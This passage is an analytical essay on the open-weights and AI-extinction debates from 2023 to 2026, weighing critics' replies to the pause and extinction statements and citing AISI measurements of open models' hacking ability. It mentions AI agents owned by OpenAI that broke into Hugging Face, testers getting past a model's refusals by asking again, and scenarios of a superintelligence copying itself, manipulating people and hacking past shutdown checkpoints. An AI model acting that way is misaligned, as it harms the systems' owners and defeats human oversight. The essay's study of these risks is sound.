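### Mozilla's statement and the letter to President Biden

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in autumn 2023, made a more modest case on behalf of a broader group. Its 1,821 signatories included LeCun, Ng, Narayanan, Algorithmic Justice League founder Joy Buolamwini, Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and ministers from France and Taiwan. It called for openness to be "a global priority", the phrase from the extinction statement.

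The signatories conceded that open models "come with risks and vulnerabilities", since malicious people can abuse them and unprepared developers can deploy them badly. But they said the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public scrutiny tends to make technology safer. They denied that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect society from large-scale harm. Hardly anybody had argued that it was, so a supporter of licensing could have agreed with much of the statement. The signatories also acknowledged that they disagreed on the practical question of how developers should manage and release open models.

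The letter to President Biden was more combative. Andreessen Horowitz sent it in protest within days of his October 2023 executive order, which would, among other things, make some developers report to the government. Its signers included LeCun, Marc Andreessen, and the heads of the AI companies Replit and Mistral. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, objected that reporting would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, according to the Press Herald. Ng, who shared the concern about open source, told the newspaper that he regretted not pushing back harder against fears of extinction. In *Open Source AI* (2023), Colin McNamara, an engineer who signed the letter, summarised its complaint that broad definitions would stifle open projects. His summary mentions biases and vulnerabilities that outsiders could find and fix in open models, but no danger of catastrophe.

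The letter also made a false claim about risk. Andreessen Horowitz told the president, and later the British Parliament, that people often called AI models "black boxes" but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Casado and another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, later admitted that it was false, and Carmack said he had not proofread the letter.

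The mistake matters because much of the case for openness depends on inspection. A programmer can often read open-source code and see what it does, but a file of weights contains billions of numbers, and people mostly can't tell from them how the model will behave. Outsiders with the weights can still run experiments that a company would not allow, some of them valuable for safety research. But if nobody can reliably understand such systems, which is part of claim 2, then publishing the weights lets more people study the problem but doesn't solve it.

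The government agreed with the letter for a time. In July 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that officials saw no reason to limit open models for the moment.

### Why open software may be a poor guide

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote the most thorough reply to the advocates, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Most of them worked at research institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had given Howard an advance copy of the white paper that Howard criticised.

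They agreed with Howard that open source had done far more good than harm, both for software and for most AI, and they thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. They worried about future models that perform a broad range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as people. Such a model might help a novice obtain a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They argued that for some of these models, the risks of publishing the weights would outweigh the benefits, at least at first.

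Users of an open model, they wrote, can remove its safeguards and also train it further to give it dangerous new abilities, so a model that passes a safety test may not stay safe once users have changed it. A developer who discovers a flaw after release can't make anyone switch to a corrected version.

Seger and colleagues expected openness to help defenders less with AI than it usually does with ordinary software. When someone finds a hole in an open-source web server, someone else writes a patch, and the people running the server install it because they are the ones at risk. With AI, researchers need a lot of time and money to find a model's flaws and often can't fix them easily. The people running the model may also have no incentive to install a fix. If a model will help design a poison, the person who wants the poison has a reason to keep the old version, and the potential victims can't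 patch a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

This does not refute Howard's point about defence, because defenders can also use a model to protect other things, such as software, laboratories and water supplies. Whether they gain more than attackers will vary by field.

Seger and colleagues thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages, giving researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers, and letting the public take part in decisions about it. They also thought governments should enforce safety rules where the stakes were high, if necessary through licences. But somebody would still decide which researchers got access and on what terms, and Howard feared whoever held that power. A university whose access depends on OpenAI's goodwill may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses the company.

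### A worked comparison with invented numbers

Howard mainly feared concentrated power, Seger and colleagues misuse, and many signatories of the extinction statement loss of control. Which policy is safer overall depends on how much each one changes each risk. Suppose Anna finds Howard convincing and Ben finds Seger and colleagues convincing. The table gives their estimates, all invented, of the chance of three catastrophes over some period. For simplicity, assume that at most one catastrophe happens and that all three are equally bad.

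| Catastrophe | Anna: open release | Anna: restriction | Ben: open release | Ben: restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Loss of control | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Concentrated power | 1% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Total | 4% | 7% | 11% | 9% |

Anna and Ben agree completely about concentrated power, and both think restriction would raise the risk of tyranny by four percentage points. Anna should prefer open release because she thinks restriction would lower the risk of misuse by only one point. Ben should prefer restriction because he thinks it would lower the risk of other disasters by six points.

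Now suppose Ben becomes much more worried about extinction and puts loss of control at 20 percent under either policy, because he has decided that the big companies are no better than anyone else at controlling AI. His total is then 27 percent for both open release and restriction, so he no longer has any reason to prefer restriction. Claim 6 therefore doesn't settle whether developers should publish weights, because an open-model advocate could fully accept it and still argue that closed companies would do no better.

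Anna's choice could also easily change even if her probabilities stayed the same. If she comes to agree with the technologist that people can recover from concentrated power, she might count it as only a fifth as bad as the other catastrophes. Her weighted totals would then be 3.2 for open release and 3.0 for restriction, so she would narrowly prefer restriction. Nobody knows the real values, and the differences between the policies are harder to estimate than the risks themselves.

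### The letters of July 2026

The July 2026 open-weights letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, brought together companies that had once disagreed about openness. Hugging Face, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Andreessen Horowitz signed it alongside OpenAI, Google and Meta. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories. The letter was quite a change for Microsoft. In 2023 its president, Brad Smith, had told Congress that he supported licensing by an independent government body, as the Press Herald noted.

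Much of the letter is about competition, cost and American leadership. On safety, the signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", chiefly that a release cannot be undone, which had troubled Seger and colleagues three years earlier. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength, and that a wide community can find weaknesses a single company would miss. They wanted rules tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They did not discuss extinction, loss of control or biological weapons.

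Anthropic published Dario Amodei's answer three days after the letter's date. He rejected a ban on open models and agreed with the signatories about access, customers' control and, at least for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. For example, he said a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. If he is right about the materials, Howard's plan to secure the DNA printers would not be enough.

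Amodei wanted tests before release to settle such questions. He did not assume that open models would fail, and mentioned new training methods that might make them safer. He also thought the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation. He was more hopeful about getting it than most people would be. The signatories also favoured testing, but protections tied to demonstrated harm could come too late for an open model, which its developer can't withdraw. Amodei's approach has a drawback too, since it lets somebody forbid a release on the basis of harm that hasn't happened.

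Neither proposal would do much about Amodei's greatest worry, that an authoritarian government would build the strongest AI and use it for military domination or repression. Such a government might release the model only to its own army and security services. Howard had feared the same kind of concentration of power, but expected licensing in democracies to cause it.

### How long a head start do defenders get?

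In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander, who takes the extinction risk seriously, was unimpressed by parts of both July texts. He wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei had praised open models without dangerous capabilities but, as far as Alexander could tell, had not said what should happen to those with them. Alexander doubted that open weights would last in the long run, but he opposed spending any effort on a ban now, partly because he thought openness might determine whether people enter the age of AGI as "free yeomen" or as "corporate serfs".

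He was not very worried about takeover because the best closed models had stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If the companies building closed models learned to control them, they would have about six months to warn everyone and prepare before an open model became equally dangerous, and they would still have better AI for defense afterwards. He added that nobody yet knew how to align AI, so the large companies did not have the problem under control either.

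He found misuse more troubling but expected governments to react in time. He predicted that hackers using open models would do billions of dollars' worth of damage, the public would panic, and governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists is zero. He argued that AI would make such people twice as effective before it made them a thousand times more effective, and that a small attack would be enough to provoke a ban. He admitted that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt between those two stages.

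Waiting for a small disaster is also a problem because a ban would not delete the copies people already had. Anyone who had kept the model used in the attack, or a stronger one released before the ban, could still use it. Alexander's plan works only if none of those models could cause the larger disaster.

The six-month lead is easier to check. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the lead in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated company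 network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

Open models were also cheaper. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it did less well there. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. When DeepSeek's model refused a few of the short tasks, the testers got past this by asking again.

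These figures are limited because the simulated network had no defenders and the institute tested only hacking. The gap in biology might be quite different. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February, but AISI warned that this did not predict when an open model would match the much larger jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 had not matched that jump when AISI and its American counterpart tested it later. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in offensive hacking, and that it did not refuse to help with attacks.

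With the help of the best closed models, a software company can find and repair many of its own flaws in a few months, but that is not much time for a hospital or town council that runs old software and has nobody to update it. In Alexander's account, defenders get even those few months only because the strongest models are closed. If the most capable developers published their weights on the day they finished training, as some open-model advocates would like, attackers would get the models at the same time as defenders.

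## How far did the replies engage what the two statements claimed?

Howard's main argument for openness would hold even if AI could wipe people out, so it doesn't settle whether AI could. Other advocates addressed that question, some much more carefully than others. Critics engage a claim if they state it fairly and give a reason, even a bad one, that bears on whether it is true. LeCun's comparison with early jets therefore counts as engagement, although it doesn't work.

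The table applies this test to eight replies. "Argued against" means the critics engaged the claim and rejected it. "Accepted" means they granted it. "Dismissed" means they rejected it without giving a relevant reason. "Part" means the mark applies to only part of the claim.

| Claim | LAION | Ng and LeCun's broadcast | Ng's June letter | Lazar, Howard and Narayanan | Howard's July essay | Mozilla | Andreessen | LeCun's October posts |
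|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Profound risks, including loss of control | Accepted (part) | Argued against (part) | Accepted (part) | Accepted | Accepted (part) | Accepted (part) | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| 2. Makers cannot reliably control their systems | Not addressed | Accepted (part) | Not addressed | Not addressed | Accepted (part) | Not addressed | Dismissed | Not addressed |
| 3. Laboratories are in a race | Accepted (part) | Accepted (part) | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
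| 4. Pause for six months | Argued against | Argued against | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Argued against | Not addressed |
| 5. New oversight | Accepted (part) | Accepted (part) | Accepted (part) | Accepted (part) | Argued against (part) | Accepted (part) | Argued against | Argued against (part) |
| 6. Real risk of extinction | Not addressed | Argued against | Argued against | Accepted | Argued against (part) | Not addressed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
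| 7. A global priority | Not addressed | Not addressed | Argued against | Argued against | Argued against | Not addressed | Argued against | Not addressed |

Many of the gaps have innocent explanations. LAION's petition and the broadcast came out before the extinction statement, though Ng and LeCun discussed extinction anyway. Howard was answering a white paper on regulation, and Mozilla's signatories wanted to make a case for openness. Each mark is also based on what someone wrote or said on one occasion. LeCun, for example, argued in much more detail in 2019 than in October 2023.

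All eight replies deal with oversight in some way, and most of the critics wanted some oversight. Mozilla's signatories hoped to help regulators "adopt tools to monitor large scale AI systems", which is close to the tracking the Future of Life Institute had asked for. Nobody argued against claim 2, that developers cannot reliably control their systems, or claim 3, that they are in a race. All five dismissals come from Andreessen's essay and LeCun's October posts.

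### Marks that a reader could dispute

Andreessen did give a reason for rejecting claims 1 and 6. Fortune (2023) quoted him as writing that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and that it won't come to life any more than a toaster will. He also called the idea that AI might develop a mind and motives of its own a "superstitious handwave", in a passage that the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2023) reproduced.

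Andreessen's reason, that AI isn't alive, would be a good answer to people who expected machines to come alive, but it doesn't address the danger of a machine that pursues a goal without wanting anything. A chess program works towards checkmate in this way, and Russell's imaginary robot disables a person in order to deliver coffee. His reply is therefore marked "dismissed". The Future of Life Institute deserves some of the blame, because its references to "digital minds" and "nonhuman minds" in the pause letter invited an answer about minds.

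He responded better to claims 4 and 7. According to Wladawsky-Berger, he thought the "single greatest risk" of AI was that China would come to dominate it. If he was right, that risk is a reason not to slow AI development, and it gives governments a different priority.

Ng's June letter, *Existential Risk?*, is a borderline case on claim 6. He mostly wrote that he was puzzled, but he also quoted the extinction statement in full and gave some reasons for doubt. One was the computer scientist Chris Manning's remark that a large, quiet majority in AI builds useful software and doesn't share the fears of the loud people worried about extinction. This is a fair kind of reply to a list of experts' names, though the 2022 survey the institute had cited suggests that the worried experts were not a small minority.

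Lazar and colleagues answered the extinction statement most directly. They granted the risk but disputed how much priority it should get, which is what the statement is about.

In July, Howard was less careful about extinction than about licensing. He wrote "We have time" and cited a 114-page analysis by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK, who put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 percent. This gave a reason for disputing the timing of claim 6. But the estimate is a fairly definite prediction, and Howard wrote twice in the same essay that there is no data for definitive predictions about how far AI can go.

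Howard accepted the part of claim 1 about profound risks, since he thought AI might become powerful enough to destroy a society. He said little about loss of control except that models only calculate numbers until somebody uses them. The white paper had linked to an article predicting a possible AI coup. Howard called the robot apocalypse "a striking and engaging idea" and recommended "maturity and a cool head".

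Of the replies, LeCun's October posts most clearly failed to address claims 1 and 6, because Tegmark had just asked him for arguments and he responded with an accusation of lobbying. The accusation is relevant to claim 5, since rules that a few companies design for their own benefit are likely to be bad.

On claim 3, Schuhmann and colleagues described the large AI companies as often driven by short-term profit, and Ng thought developers were competing too hard to stop. Both agreed with the institute that developers were in a hurry, but disagreed with it about whether anyone should try to stop them. Howard titled one section of his essay "The race", but he meant the scramble for access to full models that he expected licensing to cause.

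### Did anyone answer claim 2?

Claim 2 should have been the easiest of the seven to check in 2023, because it is about systems that already existed. It also supports claim 1, since people who can't control GPT-4 have less reason to expect to control something much stronger.

LeCun conceded much of this. In the April broadcast he listed making AI systems controllable among the real problems that somebody had to deal with. He blamed the difficulty of controlling models like GPT-4 on their design, which produces text one piece at a time, and expected new ideas to make later systems much more controllable. He may still be right about later systems, but companies went on building around language models, so his answer didn't help with the systems that the institute wanted to pause.

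LAION seemed to think the problem was secrecy. Schuhmann and colleagues said that researchers who could see the training data would "understand precisely what these models learn and how they function". But OpenAI's engineers already had GPT-4's training data, and according to the Future of Life Institute they still didn't understand the model.

Andreessen asserted the opposite of claim 2. Wladawsky-Berger quoted his description of AI as "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". Companies do control their models in the sense that they decide where the models run, who may use them and whether to sell them. The institute was asking whether a company can predict what its model will do and make it do something else. A company can have the first kind of control without the second, as when OpenAI lost track of the agents it owned that broke into Hugging Face in July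 2026.

Lazar and colleagues came close to contradicting claim 2 when they included existing AI systems among "the things we can study, understand and control". But they meant how people design and use these systems. People can control that to some extent even if a model's behaviour surprises them, so "not addressed" seems the fairer mark.

The institute overstated claim 2. Developers can predict and control quite a lot about their models, so a critic could have made a decent case against it. Ng pointed out that models trained to follow instructions were much less toxic than earlier ones. He could have used this to argue that control was improving faster than the institute admitted. Instead he used it to recommend more work on safety and no pause, which left claim 2 largely unanswered.

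### An uncertain risk and a certain doom

Both texts warn of a risk without predicting a disaster. The Future of Life Institute wrote that AI systems "can pose profound risks", and the Center for AI Safety asked the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Showing that AI takeover isn't bound to happen contradicts neither text, just as pointing out that engines usually work doesn't refute a mechanic who tells a pilot there is a 1 in 50 chance of engine failure.

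In 2019, Zador and LeCun showed that intelligence doesn't have to bring a wish to dominate. This refutes the belief that every clever machine will turn on its makers, but it doesn't rule out that some will. In the broadcast, LeCun went further and said there was no reason for AI systems to want to dominate, but he was relying on every designer to choose good objectives.

Ng mostly avoided the mistake. He called it implausible that an AI would outwit billions of people for decades, maybe for centuries, to come. This is an estimate of the risk and, if correct, would answer claim 6. Andreessen also avoided the mistake, because he compared AI to a toaster, which cannot plot a murder, and so in effect put the risk at zero. But to support that estimate he had to rule out every way the risk could arise, and he ruled out only one.

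LeCun's own estimate of the chance of doom is uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists it as 0 percent, Hinton's as about 50, and those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two of the most pessimistic researchers, as almost 100. But Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a 2023 post that gives LeCun's figure as below 1 percent. An estimate of zero contradicts claim 6, but someone who put the chance at 0.5 percent could sincerely sign the extinction statement, because that would mean an expected loss of 40 million people out of 8 billion.

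None of these figures is a measurement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that no standard method exists for calculating them, and that "doom" can mean extinction, a permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation. Still, somebody who gives a number very close to 0 or 100 needs better evidence than somebody who admits being unsure.

The signatories' side also exaggerated. The Center for AI Safety headlined its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". In the statement itself, the center had asked people to give the two dangers similar priority but had not claimed that they were equally large. The center also announced that its coalition was "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, although signatures can't establish that. Critics who had read the press release had some excuse for answering a bolder claim than the one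 people signed.

### Who had to prove what?

People who make a claim usually have to support it. The center gave no reasons in its extinction statement, so critics who knew only that statement could fairly reply that they had seen none. Ng replied roughly this way and promised to ask for the reasons. Critics who called the danger ridiculous were also making a claim, and they needed to support it.

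The Future of Life Institute offered more, listing 12 works in support of claim 1, on subjects from power-seeking AI to the effect of language models on jobs. For its statement that the top AI laboratories acknowledged the risks, it cited two news articles, one about Altman and one about Hassabis. A fair critic had to answer the best argument among the 12 works, but not every work, since some have little to do with loss of control. Russell's book and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI were the obvious candidates. LAION, Ng in his June letter, Lazar and colleagues, and Mozilla's signatories discussed none of the 12. LeCun had at least argued with Russell directly four years earlier.

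The institute could have made this easier by putting the argument in the letter. An organisation that wants governments to halt part of an industry ought to explain the danger to its readers. A paragraph on Russell's coffee robot would have helped more than a dozen references.

The burden of proof is different when people have to decide what to do, because they must act before anything has been proved. The Future of Life Institute placed it on developers, saying they should build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence should increase with the size of the possible effects. The institute claimed ample legal precedent for its standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But its example, the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires only that systems "do not pose unreasonable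 safety risk". That is a weaker standard, which cars meet even though they kill people every day.

Howard placed the burden of proof on regulators. The white paper argued that uncertainty about the best approach should not impede immediate action, and he answered that perhaps it should. He recommended the medical rule "do no harm" and quoted two policy analysts who also proposed a pause, but for legislators, who would put new rules for generative AI "temporarily on hold".

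His reason was that society may be unable to undo a bad rule. The institute could make the same argument against training a system that nobody can control, so both sides seem to think that anyone who wants to take an irreversible step should have to justify it. By that standard, a six-month pause needs less justification than licensing, because governments can let it end. Publishing the weights of a very capable model needs much more, because nobody can take them back. This is awkward for Howard, who wanted society to make choices that "preserve optionality in the future". Lazar and colleagues were closer to the institute on this point than one might expect, because they endorsed the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof that it is coming.

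The pause letter's signatories also had to show that a pause would reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 1 percent and that a six-month delay would remove a hundredth of it. The pause would then save an expected 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people, and one would have to compare that with the number of people a better model might have helped in the meantime. If the delay did not reduce the risk, it would save nobody, however large the risk was. The institute did not estimate the reduction in the letter, and neither did LAION, Ng or LeCun, who thought a pause would do harm.

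### Three scholarly assessments

Swoboda and colleagues wrote out three popular arguments against worrying about extinction as numbered premises and tested each premise. They deliberately didn't ask whether any particular critic believed every premise. They found little support for the argument about distraction. The other two arguments resemble replies from 2023.

Swoboda and colleagues examined what they called the argument from human frailty, which is close to Lazar and colleagues' point about the "rogue human". According to this argument, AI threatens everyone only if people are careless, foolish or malicious. Society already has good reasons to deal with those faults, so it has little need to spend money on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues replied that people may have to study takeover to find out which human faults matter most. They also noted that a defender can rescue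 the argument by calling every conceivable failure a human one, but the argument is then true of any technology and gives no guidance on AI in particular.

The other is the checkpoints argument, which LeCun summed up as "you just don't build it". Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to build it, let it run an economy without them, let it get at weapons, and fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. Swoboda and colleagues thought the later checkpoints nearly useless, because a superintelligence could copy itself, manipulate people and hack its way to whatever it needed. They had more hope for the checkpoint before anyone builds it, if people recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. They noted that the pause letter was an attempt to use this checkpoint, and that no laboratory joined in.

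They dealt with the later checkpoints too quickly. They defined a superintelligence as far better than people in virtually every domain, and then concluded that people couldn't stop it. LeCun would ask why defenders with powerful AI of their own couldn't stop it either, and the definition doesn't settle that question. They also left out two of the more serious arguments from 2023, that machines have no motive to take over and that restrictions would concentrate power.

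Field wanted to know why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements. The survey software then gave each of them one of four short texts to read, and 87 went on to the final part and rated the statements again. The table shows the average first ratings for five of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

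| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
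| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Of the respondents, 43 percent thought the risks were overstated and 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have believed both. They rejected the idea that doom was certain but accepted that there was a risk, and few of the public critics did so as plainly.

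Field suspected that many sceptics don't know the arguments. He reported that 63 percent of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. (He wrote in his abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but his detailed results show that 21 percent knew it well or fairly well.) Respondents who knew the idea better were less inclined to think the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. People who don't fear AI have less reason to read about its dangers, so the lack of fear may come first. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in the subject, who alone could have produced much of the correlation.

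His reading experiment provides little support for the theory. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing of the four, but none of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, though a few minutes' reading may not be enough to do so. Ignorance also can't explain LeCun's views, since he was debating instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collected sceptical arguments shortly before the pause letter and sorted them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". Many of the later replies fit its headings. Ng's description of AGI as a 50-year journey fits the "Crux of Time Illusion", and Andreessen's belief that people control AI fits "We Will Be in Control". The paper quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 compared work on AGI safety to engineering airbags before anyone had thought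 of cars. LeCun made almost the same comparison eight years later, using seat belts, so he had had plenty of time to consider the answers to it.

But classifying arguments by their mistakes doesn't show that they are mistaken. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy suggested asking doubters to prove that superintelligence is impossible, which reverses the usual burden of proof. They also argued that even the tiniest probability counts against the sceptics if one multiplies it by infinity. That reasoning would justify nearly any policy and its opposite, since a pause might also have some tiny chance of leading to extinction. They could also be as suspicious of their critics' motives as Andreessen was. In their introduction they promised to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", although they later wrote that they could not in good faith comment on hidden agendas.

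Their distinction between denial and scepticism is more useful. Deniers reject the danger outright, while sceptics accept that there is some risk but question how large it is. Andreessen was a denier in this sense, and Lazar and colleagues were sceptics. Howard fits neither description well, because his main worry was that measures to reduce the danger would do more harm than the danger itself.
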